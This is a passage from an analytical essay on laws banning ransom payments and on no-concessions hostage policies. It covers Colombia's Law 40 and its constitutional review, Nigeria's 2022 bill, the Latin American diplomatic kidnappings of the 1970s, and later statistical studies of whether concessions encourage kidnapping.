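Public officials who helped with a payment would lose their posts and could not hold public office for ten years. If a company's managers helped pay a kidnapped employee's ransom, the government could cancel the company's state contracts. It had to expel foreign subcontractors who did the same.

The law also gave prosecutors control over property. As soon as they had reliable news of a kidnapping, they had to list everything owned by the victim, the victim's spouse or partner, and relatives as distant as uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces. The relatives had to declare their assets under oath. They could still use their property and run their businesses, but they needed a prosecutor's permission to sell or mortgage anything outside the ordinary course of business. Prosecutors could extend these controls to friends and companies if they had good reason to expect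 those people or companies to provide ransom money.

Banks had to report unusual withdrawals by a victim's family and wait up to ten days for permission to release the money. They faced heavy fines for releasing large sums or lending money for a ransom. Anyone who paid a ransom lost the right to sue to get the money back. Insurance against ransom payments was void, and insurers who sold it faced fines.

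The Italian rules discouraged families from reporting a kidnapping, and the Colombian rules were better designed in this respect. A Colombian family that reported a kidnapping and cooperated could agree with prosecutors on arrangements that left its property alone. People who knew directly of a kidnapping and failed to report it risked six months to a year in prison.

Law 40 also raised the penalties for kidnappers, with a basic sentence of 25 to 40 years for kidnapping for ransom or political ends. A further 8 to 20 years applied if, for example, the kidnappers held the victim for more than 15 days or obtained what they had demanded. Kidnappers who held someone for 16 days therefore faced 33 to 60 years even if the hostage came home unharmed. Murder committed to carry out or hide another crime carried 40 to 60 years, and no prison sentence could exceed 60, so there was little extra punishment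 for killing a hostage. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini identified the same problem in Italy.

Kidnappers who let a hostage go within 15 days without getting anything could have their sentences cut by up to half. But the reduction did not apply if they had threatened to kill or injure someone to get the ransom, as kidnappers usually do.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Alberto Zuleta Londoño, a citizen, challenged nine articles of the law. He argued that the state protects life partly through police and courts and partly by not obstructing people it has failed to defend. In his view, a kidnapping showed that the state had already failed, and forbidding payment at that point meant asking the victim to risk death for the freedom of others, a burden nobody else had to bear.

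The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) largely accepted this. The judges asked whether the state may require people to sacrifice their own or someone else's life or freedom for the general interest. They started from Kant's principle that a person is an end and never merely a means, and concluded that the general interest can override property rights but cannot override life and liberty unless the person freely accepts the sacrifice.

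They then turned to necessity, a defence in Colombia's penal code that justifies an otherwise criminal act. It had four conditions, and the Corte Constitucional found that families who pay a ransom generally meet them:

- The act protects someone's rights from a present or imminent danger. A hostage has already lost their freedom and may be killed at any time.
- There is no other way to avoid the danger. The judges said that the authorities usually fail to free the hostage.
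- The person acting did not cause the danger. The victim and the family merely had the bad luck to be chosen.
- The person acting has no legal duty to face the danger. Soldiers and police have such a duty, but civilians do not.

The second condition is the most disputable, and the judges gave no figures for it. The president's adviser on human rights, Carlos Vicente de Roux, had told them that the authorities were rescuing more and more hostages when families reported promptly. Another citizen, Vicente Emilio Gaviria, argued that judges should decide in each case whether a family had any alternative, and that a family should be able to plead necessity only after going to the authorities.

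In the judges' view, Congress could not have removed the necessity defence for ransom payments. They said it could have done so if the defence were only a rule Congress had made, but the defence follows from the constitution, which makes protecting life the reason the authorities exist. They reasoned that if the authorities cannot protect life, people may act for themselves, and no ordinary law can make that a crime.

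The Court added that even a ban without criminal penalties would be unconstitutional. It said such a ban would also be absurd, like forbidding people to die or fall ill, because a person who pays under threat has not truly consented. The analogy is poor because a family can refuse to pay, and ransom bans are meant to influence that choice. The judges' remarks addressed what they called a side issue, but left little room for milder measures such as fines.

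The judges made two further arguments against the ban. The constitution forbids cruel treatment, and they thought it was cruel to stop a family from using its only means of rescue. The constitution also requires people to help others whose lives are in danger, so in the judges' view a person who pays a ransom is doing a civic duty.

The Court called the claim that ransoms harm society by strengthening criminals a half-truth. It reasoned that the hostage is in danger now, whereas the harm to society is only potential and occurs only if the authorities fail to stop the next kidnapping. This reply is weak because the Court's own case for letting families pay was that the authorities often fail, and if they do, the next kidnapping is quite likely.

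### Present hostages and future victims

The Corte Constitucional took essentially the same position as Block and Tinsley, that ransom bans punish the victim. The fullest reply came in a partial dissent by one of its judges, Vladimiro Naranjo Mesa, whose first draft of the ruling the other judges had rejected.

Naranjo argued that a ban serves everyone's interest, including that of the family it forbids to pay. He relied on an old ethical principle that an act with one good and one bad effect can be right if the person intends only the good one and has a serious enough reason to act. He thought that someone who refuses to pay intends to protect society and merely accepts the danger to the hostage, while someone who pays directly gives the kidnappers what they want in return for a benefit that may never come.

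His examples were a soldier who risks death for the country and a doctor who treats infectious patients. Both risk their own lives in work with known dangers, but a ransom ban makes a family risk someone else's life. Naranjo called obeying the ban an ordinary duty of solidarity, not heroism. The acting inspector general, Mauricio Echeverry Gutiérrez, told the Court that it was heroism, which the law could never demand.

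Naranjo also called it a proven fact that about 60 per cent of the people whose ransoms were paid did not come back alive. De Roux had made a weaker claim, that in more than 60 per cent of cases payment did not guarantee the victim's life or physical safety. Naranjo's version is hard to believe, because in Italy about 12 per cent of hostages died. If payment failed so often, many families would presumably have stopped paying even without a law.

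A better argument in the dissent is that people could agree to a ban in advance, before anyone knows who will be kidnapped. Counting only deaths, they would have reason to agree if the ban cut kidnappings by a larger factor than it raised the death rate among hostages. At Italy's death rate of 12 per cent, for example, a ban that halved kidnappings would reduce deaths as long as fewer than 24 per cent of the remaining hostages died. Agreement in advance would also partly meet the Court's condition that people accept the sacrifice freely. Naranjo stressed the million signatures, but the majority replied that the people who signed had not seen the text of the bill.

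José Manuel Barreto Soler of the Andean Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, told the Court that the interests of hostages and the public would conflict only if the law reduced kidnapping. Until someone had shown that it did, the state was sacrificing the lives of actual hostages in the hope of protecting future ones. Barreto would have opposed the law in any case, because he thought human rights came before the interests of the state. But his point about evidence also matters to people who are willing to weigh one group's lives against another's.

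Naranjo's conclusion was closer to the majority's than his reasoning suggests. He accepted that people acting out of necessity should not be punished under article 12, but he wanted to keep the controls on property, banks and loans. The result would have resembled the Italian system.

### What remained of the ban

| Rule in Law 40 | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Prison for negotiating or arranging a ransom | The Court exempted anyone with a legal justification, such as necessity (1993) |
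| Penalties for officials and companies that help to pay | The Court added the same exemption (1993) |
| Controls on the family's property, bank withdrawals and loans | The Court struck them down (1993) |
| Loss of the right to sue for the ransom's return | The Court struck it down (1993) |
| Prison for transactions that raise ransom money | The Court struck it down in ruling C-213/94 (1994) |
| Ransom insurance void, with fines for insurers | The Court upheld it (1993) |
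| Longer sentences for kidnapping and murder | The Court upheld them (1993 and 1994) |

Ruling C-213/94 also removed part of an article that denied conditional release and similar benefits to people accused or convicted under the law. It left in place the longer sentences for extortion and the duty to report known kidnappers.

After November 1993, the state could still punish someone who arranged a ransom for profit or to enrich the kidnappers, but not a family trying to save a relative. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-804/03* (2003) explains that a new penal code, passed in 2000, replaced the criminal provisions of Law 40. The code again made it a crime to negotiate a ransom or arrange ransom insurance, except for humanitarian reasons. The government wanted to raise the penalty to between three and five years, but the Senate objected. In December 2001 Congress voted to abolish the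 offence, with effect from the end of January 2002.

Colombia's chief prosecutor argued that the change would harm the fight against kidnapping. The Corte Constitucional let it stand, saying that criminal law should be a last resort. The court noted that ransom insurance was still void under Law 40 and that insurers who sold it still faced fines.

### Did kidnapping fall while the ban was in force?

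In 1993 both sides used the same official figures. The Defence Ministry told the Court that kidnappings had risen from 259 in 1987 to 709 in 1988 and 1,717 in 1991, then fallen to 1,320 in 1992. There were 579 in the first five months of 1993, down 273 (32 per cent) from the same months of 1992. The ministry gave some credit to the law but more to the security forces, public solidarity and a publicity campaign. It said the decline had begun in October 1992, when the bill was being drafted.

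The ministry's own numbers do not support that date. They imply the following totals, which its report did not set out side by side:

| Period | Kidnappings | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–May 1992 | 852 | 170 |
| June–September 1992 | 224 | 56 |
| October–December 1992 | 244 | 81 |
| January–May 1993 | 579 | 116 |

Kidnapping had therefore dropped sharply by the summer of 1992, before drafting of the law began. Kidnappings were more common in the law's first months than in the seven months before it. The 32 per cent fall appears only because kidnappings were exceptionally frequent in early 1992. The ministry's report is inconsistent about the period compared, and at one point gives it as January to June. If that is correct, the monthly averages become 142, 75, 81 and 97, and the pattern stays the same.

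The figures do not support Naranjo's claim that the law had been effective, but they do not prove that it increased kidnapping either. Monthly totals vary for many reasons, and the ministry reported that they fell by an average of 7 per cent a month during early 1993.

Echeverry, who wanted the Court to strike the law down, doubted the decline was real. He thought criminal groups had changed their methods and more families were hiding kidnappings because they feared for their relatives and feared prosecution. He believed the law had frightened families more than kidnappers, and he credited the real successes to the armed forces and the specialised anti-kidnapping units, UNASE. He gave no count of hidden cases, but the risk of prosecution makes the official figures less reliable.

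The law also had little chance to become credible, because kidnappers who followed the news could see that the ban might not last. The Court had Zuleta's challenge by June 1993 and held a public hearing in August.

### The rise of the late 1990s and the fall after 2002

Kidnapping in Colombia later rose far above its level of the early 1990s. Colombian agencies have published different totals for some years, but the totals follow the same general trend. Annual kidnappings climbed in the second half of the 1990s to a peak of roughly 3,500 in 2000, were still close to 3,000 in 2002, and had fallen below 300 by 2010.

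The ban cannot explain the rise in kidnappings, because it had ended years earlier. Its removal only restored families' pre-1993 freedom to pay. If that freedom were enough to produce 3,500 kidnappings a year, Colombia should have had similar numbers in 1990 or 1991.

The usual explanation is that Colombia's guerrilla armies, the largest of which were the FARC and the ELN, were growing and paid for their war partly with ransoms. They stopped everyone at roadblocks and kept those who seemed worth a ransom, a practice Colombians called "miraculous fishing". In 1999 the ELN hijacked an airliner and, a few weeks later, abducted a whole church congregation in Cali. In 2000 the FARC announced a "tax" on the very rich and threatened to kidnap those who did not pay. Between 1998 and 2002 the FARC also controlled a large area from which the government had withdrawn its troops for peace talks, and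 could hold hostages there with little risk of rescue.

In the expected-gain formula from the first section, a roadblock lowers the cost of each kidnapping because the gang does not have to choose and follow a victim. A safe territory lowers the chance of capture. A ban on ransom payments would have made such kidnappings unprofitable only if it had led a very large share of families to refuse to pay.

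The ban is also a poor explanation for the fall in kidnappings, which came just after Congress abolished the last criminal penalty for negotiating a ransom. From 2002, President Álvaro Uribe's government expanded the army and police, put troops on the main roads and pushed the guerrillas into remote areas. Most of the right-wing paramilitary groups, which also kidnapped people, disbanded in the middle of the decade. The FARC renounced kidnapping for ransom in 2012, when the number of cases was already low, and signed a peace agreement in 2016. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, but families could legally pay ransoms throughout this period.

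Some parts of the original law stayed in force during both the rise and the fall, including the ban on ransom insurance and, subject to the Court's exemption, the penalties for companies that helped to pay. These rules may have affected the size of ransoms or how people negotiated, but because they didn't change, they cannot explain such large movements in opposite directions.

### Nigeria's 2022 bill

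On 27 April 2022 Nigeria's Senate passed an amendment to the country's terrorism law under which anyone who paid a ransom would go to prison for at least 15 years. The maximum under Colombia's article 12 had been two years. Under the Nigerian amendment, kidnappers would face the death penalty if a victim died. Opeyemi Bamidele, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, said that punishing payment would discourage kidnapping.

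In Nigeria, a bill needs the approval of both houses and the president to become law. President Muhammadu Buhari signed a new Terrorism (Prevention and Prohibition) Act in May 2022, but it is unclear whether the Senate's proposed offence of paying a ransom became law. The Act does punish the financing of terrorism, and a prosecutor might try to use that provision against someone who paid a terrorist group. But that provision is not a general ban on paying kidnappers, many of whom are ordinary bandits.

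Nigerian officials have spoken as if a ban exists. In January 2024, after kidnappers near Abuja had murdered a young woman and families were appealing publicly for ransom money, the defence minister, Mohammed Badaru Abubakar, said the law already forbade ransom payments and urged people to stop contributing. There is no well-known case of a Nigerian court convicting a family for paying.

Payments have continued. SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian consultancy, counted about 3,600 people abducted in the year to June 2023, 7,600 in the following year and 4,700 in the year to June 2025. Over those three years, the ransoms it could confirm rose from about 0.3 billion naira to 1 billion and then 2.6 billion, partly because of Nigeria's high inflation.

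The true figures could be far higher. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics estimated from a household survey that Nigerians paid about 2.2 trillion naira in ransoms between May 2023 and April 2024, roughly 2,000 times what SBM confirmed for a similar period. SBM counts only incidents it can identify, whereas the Bureau scales up answers from a sample of households. A few mistaken or exaggerated answers can therefore add a great deal to the Bureau's total. With estimates this far apart, even a large effect of the 2022 legislation on ransom payments could go unnoticed. SBM's count of victims doubled and then fell by more than a third with no known change in the law on paying, so other causes must explain most of the rise and fall.

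## The diplomatic kidnappings of the 1970s and the origin of the American policy

The American policy concerns what the government itself will do, whereas Italy, Colombia and Nigeria tried to stop private people from paying ransoms. It took shape between 1969 and 1973, when left-wing guerrillas in Latin American cities began kidnapping foreign diplomats, usually to exchange them for imprisoned comrades. Families cannot release prisoners, so the government's response mattered much more in these cases than in kidnappings for money.

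At about the same time, Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina faced groups that kidnapped people. Brazil's government made concessions, Uruguay's refused, and Argentina's refused while companies there paid ransoms.

### Brazil's concessions

In September 1969 guerrillas kidnapped Charles Burke Elbrick, the American ambassador to Brazil, and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. Brazil's military government agreed, and the kidnappers let Elbrick go. Early in 1970 guerrillas took the Japanese consul general in São Paulo, and the government gave in again. That June it released 40 prisoners for the West German ambassador. After guerrillas kidnapped the Swiss ambassador in December, it released 70, more than four times as many as it had for Elbrick.

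Brian Jenkins thinks the government's known willingness to concede invited further attempts and larger demands (*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, 2018). He led research on these kidnappings at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government.

But Brazil followed each release with a crackdown. Police reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping. The government restored the death penalty, and its interrogators often used torture. The security forces destroyed the guerrillas even though the guerrillas had won every negotiation. In the expected-gain formula, the chance of payment was close to 1 and the ransom was rising, but the chance of capture and the penalty were rising too.

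### Uruguay's refusal

The Tupamaros, a Uruguayan guerrilla group, kidnapped several prominent Uruguayans before they turned to foreigners. In March 1970 President Jorge Pacheco Areco announced that he would not give in if they took a diplomat. On 31 July they seized Dan Mitrione, an American who advised the Uruguayan police, and the Brazilian consul, Aloysio Dias Gomide. They demanded the release of about 150 prisoners.

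*The Mitrione Kidnapping in Uruguay* (Ronfeldt 1987), a RAND case study, describes how Pacheco refused to concede, negotiate or even communicate with the Tupamaros. The courts had jurisdiction over most of the prisoners, so he could not have released them on his own authority, and senior officers said they would not tolerate concessions. On 7 August the Tupamaros kidnapped Claude Fly, an American agricultural specialist, and police captured nine Tupamaro leaders, including the founder, Raúl Sendic. The Tupamaros killed Mitrione three days later.

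In 1987, Sendic said the leaders had decided to hold Mitrione indefinitely if the government kept refusing, but the arrests cut them off from his guards, who did not know what to do when the deadline came and carried out the threat. If that is true, the arrests contributed to Mitrione's death. Ronfeldt saw no significant advantage in refusing to communicate and thought the refusal had surely hurt Mitrione's chances.

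The other hostages survived. The Tupamaros freed Dias Gomide in February 1971 after a ransom was paid, ostensibly by his family, and released Fly after he had a heart attack. They also held the British ambassador, Geoffrey Jackson, for eight months in 1971. Many people saw his release as a victory for refusing to concede, but the Tupamaros said they no longer needed him because 106 of their comrades had just escaped from prison. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that £42,000 had also been paid in secret.

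Ronfeldt concludes that the refusal did not deter later kidnappings, citing those of Fly and Jackson. Fly's kidnapping is weak evidence because it came before Mitrione's death had shown how firm Pacheco was. Jackson's is better evidence because it came afterward. After Jackson's kidnapping, the Tupamaros turned to kidnapping Uruguayans for what they called revolutionary justice rather than extortion. Ronfeldt rightly counts this as more kidnapping, but the change of purpose is also what one would expect from a group that had given up on extorting anything from Pacheco. The mass escape may also have made prisoner exchanges less urgent.

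The Tupamaros also had reasons to kidnap diplomats that did not depend on concessions. Under what they called Plan Satan, they sought to provoke a political crisis and foreign intervention that would bring down the government. A refusal to make concessions could serve that purpose well. Brazil was angry about the kidnapping of its consul, and its army went on alert near the Uruguayan border.

However, killing Mitrione hurt the group badly. Polls showed a sharp fall in sympathy for them, parliament voted unanimously to suspend some civil rights, and so many citizens came forward with information that the police could not use it all. Selten's model allows for this kind of loss when a kidnapper kills a hostage.

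### Argentina and the turn to companies

Argentina's government also refused to make concessions. It prohibited private ransoms as well but, according to Jenkins, rarely interfered when companies negotiated. Latin American guerrillas worried at first that taking cash would make them look like common criminals, so in May 1971 a group that had kidnapped corporate executives asked their company to pay for things like food for poor neighbourhoods, and the company did.

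In the next case the kidnappers demanded that the government release prisoners and that the company rehire dismissed workers and give poor children $1 million worth of shoes and school supplies. The government rejected the demands and sent its forces to find the hideout, and the hostage died in the rescue attempt. In 1972 kidnappers asked only for cash and got it.

Ransom demands soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins notes that the Tupamaros had needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, an amount Argentina's guerrillas could raise with one kidnapping. Foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, but the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead, and the companies felt just as obliged to get them back.

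Jenkins suggests that the government's hard line diverted kidnappers from officials to executives. Such displacement is a serious problem for any policy that binds only the government. But the evidence is a sequence of events in one country, and guerrillas who needed money for a growing campaign might have targeted companies even if the government had been releasing prisoners.

Better-documented cases of displacement from the same period involve embassy security. Jenkins (1981), in *Embassies Under Siege*, reviewed 48 embassy takeovers between 1971 and 1980. Extra security seemed to have deterred attacks on the embassies targeted most often, but in several cases the terrorists turned to less well-guarded ones.

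### Why RAND credited the destruction of the groups

By the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in all three countries.

| Country | Response to demands | What the kidnappers did next | What ended the kidnappings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Government released prisoners | Took more diplomats and demanded more prisoners | Mass arrests and torture |
| Uruguay | Government refused, but there was at least one private ransom | Took more foreigners, then Uruguayans | Army crackdown with torture and death squads |
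| Argentina | Government refused, but companies paid | Took executives for ever larger ransoms | The "dirty war" |

In 1972 the State Department asked RAND to study how to bargain for hostages. In 1975 Jenkins and his colleague Ralph Strauch reported little correlation between a government's policy on concessions and whether further kidnappings occurred. Kidnapping had declined under three different policies, and in each country the decline came when the security forces destroyed the groups responsible.

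They did it by brutal repression. All three states tortured prisoners and arrested people arbitrarily, and death squads operated in Uruguay. Argentina's dirty war began as a campaign against guerrillas and became an attempt by the military regime to destroy all opposition. Jenkins says that crediting these methods with the decline does not mean endorsing them.

Turkey's experience was similar. Krahenbuhl (1977), in *Political Kidnappings in Turkey, 1971-1972*, studied three kidnappings for RAND. The Turkish government refused the main demands each time, and four of the eight hostages died. Krahenbuhl found that policy on concessions mattered relatively little for deterrence. The authorities ended the kidnappings by relentlessly pursuing the groups. During that pursuit, they arrested more than 4,000 people, and much of the country lived under martial law for over two years. The death penalty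 made things worse, because three later terrorist acts were attempts to free leaders sentenced to hang.

Democracies can catch kidnappers too. Ransom kidnapping was fairly common in the United States in the 1920s and early 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son, Congress brought in the FBI and increased the penalties. Families kept paying ransoms, but Jenkins says the police caught nearly every kidnapper, and professional criminals gave up the crime. Better policing had the same effect in the first section's invented example.

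RAND's comparison is weak because it covered only a few countries, with a handful of kidnappings each, and did not separate the effect of concessions from the effect of repression. Even if Brazil's prisoner releases doubled kidnappings while its guerrillas were active, kidnapping would still have stopped once the security forces had destroyed the groups, and the comparison would show no lasting difference.

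The period before the groups collapsed should be more informative. Guerrillas in Brazil seized four foreign diplomats in about 15 months, while the Tupamaros in Uruguay seized four foreigners in under six months. This pattern doesn't look like deterrence, but the Uruguayan kidnappings were part of a single planned campaign, and we can't tell from so few cases what would have happened if Pacheco had given in.

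Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusals do not deter it. Brazil's guerrillas could see that diplomats were worth taking, but a group in a country that refuses may still hope for a private ransom, publicity or a change of mind by the government.

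*RAND's Research on Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977) summarised a review of 77 international hostage incidents, in which hostage-takers ran little risk of death or capture and usually got at least part of what they wanted. Even when governments rejected their demands, they usually escaped punishment. Refusing demands also endangered hostages when it led to an armed rescue. RAND's early research found that 79 per cent of the hostages who died did so in rescue attempts.

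### From host governments to Khartoum

When guerrillas kidnapped Elbrick in 1969, the United States held that a host country must protect diplomats and do whatever it takes to get them back. With tacit American approval, Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico also released prisoners in exchange for American diplomats. The United States recovered its diplomats this way and could still say that it had made no concessions itself.

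This arrangement required host governments to concede, and Pacheco was unwilling to. Ronfeldt quotes State Department guidance from the first days of the Mitrione case, which warned against giving Uruguay any chance to disclaim responsibility for the case. On 4 August 1970 John Crimmins, a senior State Department official, reminded Uruguay's ambassador that Brazil had given in out of regard for human life, and that Brazilians had approved. The department was also willing to help fund a secret payment, which it wanted to describe as a reward for information.

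Half an hour before the Tupamaros' deadline, Secretary of State William Rogers sent a cable telling the American ambassador to raise with Uruguay's government the idea of threatening to kill Sendic and other prisoners if Mitrione died (National Security Archive 2010). Uruguay's foreign minister replied that his type of government did not allow this, but that he understood someone had indirectly warned the prisoners that a death squad would go after their relatives.

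On 10 August, after Mitrione's death, a State Department spokesman said the United States had not pressed Uruguay to meet all the demands because doing so would only have encouraged other groups to kidnap Americans. This was the department's first public statement of its views on the Latin American kidnappings. American officials had been trying to arrange a payment the day before. The ambassador had privately made the same argument about prisoner releases on 1 August, so officials had not simply invented it afterwards. But Jenkins says the main aim at the time was to keep the host government responsible, not to deter kidnappers.

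Attitudes hardened as kidnappings spread. In March 1971 Turkish militants seized four American airmen and demanded $400,000. Krahenbuhl reports that Washington told its ambassador in Ankara that it would not pay ransom in such cases, and that the Turkish government asked it not to pay. Four days later police came to the hideout on unrelated business. The kidnappers panicked and fled, and the airmen walked out. Krahenbuhl thinks this lucky escape may have made the new policy look successful.

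On 1 March 1973 members of Black September, a Palestinian group, seized the American ambassador to Sudan, his deputy and a Belgian diplomat at a reception in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Palestinians in Israeli prisons and of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968. The next day a reporter asked President Richard Nixon about Sirhan. Nixon said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so" (*The President's News Conference*, 1973). He also said that an American official was on his way for discussions, so he had not ruled out talks.

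Radio stations in the Middle East broadcast the remark, and the hostage-takers heard it. Hours later they murdered all three men. The order of events does not prove that Nixon's words caused the murders, but they can't have made the hostages safer. Nixon's answer to a question about one prisoner then became general policy, Jenkins writes, and nobody had first compared the alternatives.

Deterrence became the main justification for the policy. Jenkins remembers frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, Rogers's successor, over RAND's findings, but the policy stayed in place. An American posted to Brazil at the time, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), recalls that Nixon seemed to be abandoning diplomats but thinks in retrospect that Nixon protected them by removing the rewards for kidnapping. In Brazil, though, the Brazilian government supplied the rewards, so an American refusal could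 not remove them.

Other arguments for refusing were that ransoms pay for more attacks and that releasing convicted prisoners undermines the courts. Jenkins also remembers Rogers slamming a fist into his palm each time he said that the country needed a "masculine policy". A policy with these aims can be worth keeping even if it deters nobody, but its defenders then have to justify it by those aims.

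### What the policy did not cover

Because the pledge bound only the government, kidnappers still had several other ways to profit from taking Americans.

Families and companies could still pay ransoms themselves. The State Department advised them not to and would not help them plan a payment, but its rules had no provision for stopping them. Inside the United States, the FBI often helped families who were paying ordinary criminals and used the exchange to catch the kidnappers.

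Other governments could still concede. In 1985 terrorists hijacked an American airliner, forced it to land in Lebanon and demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. They murdered one passenger. Israel released some prisoners during the crisis, which it said had nothing to do with the hijacking, and 700 more after the last hostages were free. The United States had promised only that it would not retaliate against Lebanon, so officially it had kept to its policy.

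In hijackings before 2001, the rule was instead to put the passengers' safety first and fly where the hijackers wanted. When Croatian separatists hijacked an American airliner in 1976 and demanded that five newspapers print their manifesto, the papers did so and the government did not interfere. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended this approach, because a hijacked plane could now be used as a weapon.

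The policy also allowed prisoner exchanges in war. The United States recovered prisoners from the Viet Cong in 1973, and in 2014 it exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. In The Hill's *Why the US swaps prisoners but doesn't pay ransom*, Jenkins argues that such exchanges are an old part of war and do not finance the enemy, but he concedes that they may reward the enemy for capturing soldiers.

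Each exception has a reasonable explanation, but Jenkins says the distinctions make sense only in light of American history and may look inconsistent to foreigners.

### Arms for hostages

The United States also broke the rule it did have. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly traded arms to Iran for three of the Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The captors were Shia groups backed by Iran, and the administration expected Iran to use its influence over them. The groups wanted Kuwait to release their imprisoned comrades, and holding the Americans also protected them against American retaliation.

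The three hostages were released one at a time, but in September and October 1986 kidnappers in Beirut took three more Americans. Jenkins compares the hostages to a bank account from which the captors could make withdrawals while depositing new hostages. News reports exposed the arms sales to Iran in late 1986, which ended them.

American voters did not learn of the secret deals for over a year, but Iran knew about them, and the captors could hardly have missed the connection between Iran's requests and its new weapons. The people the pledge was supposed to deter were therefore among the first to know it was false, and other groups found out when the story became public.

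A government that has paid in secret will find it hard to regain credibility, because outsiders can't tell a secret payment from no payment. RAND found in the 1970s that some terrorists believed successful rescues were cover stories for ransoms. When al-Qaeda's Syrian branch released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after talks with Qatar, many people assumed that someone had paid, although his family and the American and Qatari governments denied it.

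Sandler and Arce suggest binding the government by law as one remedy. Jenkins opposes this in The Times of Israel's *Shunning hostage-takers does nothing to discourage them, expert says* (2014) because he can imagine cases in which a government should creatively depart from its policy, but hostage-takers can imagine such cases too.

Stories of governments taking a hard line may be no more reliable than denials that they paid ransom. In 1985 kidnappers in Beirut took four Soviet diplomats and murdered one. According to a story that many Americans admired, Soviet agents then cut off the ear of a relative of the kidnappers' leader, and the kidnappers released the other three. Soviet officials later told Jenkins that Moscow had instead pressed Syria to stop attacking the militia the kidnappers were acting for, which would have been a concession.

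American and British hostages in Lebanon suffered heavily because of their governments' official position. French and German hostages came home sooner, and Jenkins reports suspicions that their governments had secretly negotiated ransoms. The last surviving American and British hostages were not released until 1991.

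## American and British refusals since 2001: why the studies disagree

In October 2012 David Cohen, the US Treasury official responsible for fighting terrorist finance, claimed in a London speech that refusing to pay was working. Jenkins quotes him as saying that kidnappers seemed to "prefer not to take U.S. or UK hostages", almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom. Researchers could test this with far more data than RAND had in the 1970s, because jihadist groups (armed Islamist movements such as al-Qaeda) had been kidnapping Westerners in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Sahara for a decade and would soon do so in Syria.

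Three studies followed between 2015 and 2017. One found that concessions lead to more kidnappings and recommended that governments refuse them. The other two found no sign that refusal had protected Americans or Britons from kidnapping, but much evidence that they were more likely to die if kidnapped. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

### Kidnappings after concessions

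Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, asked whether kidnappings become more frequent after kidnappers get what they want. Sandler had also co-written the 1988 model of the pledge never to concede. The three researchers used records of politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 and sorted the victims' countries into three groups: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and the "Concessionaires", which were Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of those ten countries are also in the second group, so the results for the second and third groups are not independent.

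Jenkins's review gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Victims' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, people who kidnapped Americans won concessions more often than people who kidnapped citizens of the Concessionaires. Jenkins thinks this may reflect concessions by other governments on behalf of Americans, as well as the secret arms sales to Iran. Even after 2001, about one American or British case in ten ended in a concession.

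The statistical method is a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. Kidnappings of any one group's citizens are rare and irregular, so the model treats the number in each month as a random draw around an average rate. If the average is two a month, about one month in seven will have none by chance.

The average rate depends on earlier events, including the kidnappers' past successes in winning concessions. In a Poisson model the rate is usually written as

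λ = exp(a + bx + other factors)

where x measures those successes and b their effect. Because of the exponential, each factor multiplies the rate. A b of 0.63 multiplies it by 1.87, so an average of two kidnappings a month becomes about 3.7.

Changepoints are dates at which a and b can change, perhaps because a new group has taken up kidnapping. The model estimates these dates from the data and, because it is Bayesian, assigns probabilities to a range of possible dates and effects instead of giving a single estimate.

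Brandt and his co-authors found that concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978, the range was 26 to 57 per cent. According to Jenkins, they estimated that concessions had raised the rate of kidnappings by 80 per cent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the Concessionaires after 2008. They credited the United States and Britain with avoiding an 87 per cent increase by keeping to their no-concessions policy.

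The 87 per cent figure is an estimate of what more concessions would have done, not an observed difference in kidnappings of Americans and Britons. It presumably rests on the few concessions that their kidnappers did win.

Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release, quotes Sandler's summary that each hostage freed by a concession means roughly one more taken. But the effect is a percentage increase, so the number of extra victims depends on how common kidnapping already is. If a country has one kidnapping a month and the effect lasts a month, an 87 per cent increase is close to one extra victim. If it has four a month, the increase is more than three. The press release lists 84 American victims since 2001, or roughly one every two months, so on the same assumption a concession would lead to about half an extra kidnapping.

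Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because kidnappings come in waves. While a capable group is active, it takes hostages one month, collects ransoms the next and keeps taking hostages, whether or not the ransoms encouraged it. The model allows for abrupt changes in the rate, but a wave that builds gradually could still look like the effect of concessions.

The dates 2006 and 2008 are a reason for caution. In January 2007 an Algerian group renamed itself al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM) and went on to kidnap Europeans across the Sahara. Ransoms very probably helped it grow, but so did weak governments and a huge desert where it could hide hostages.

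Brandt and colleagues also found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists in recent decades. RAND had concluded that the kidnappings of the 1970s ended because the groups responsible were destroyed. The two findings may be compatible, since a group can lose members and survive.

### Counting hostages by passport

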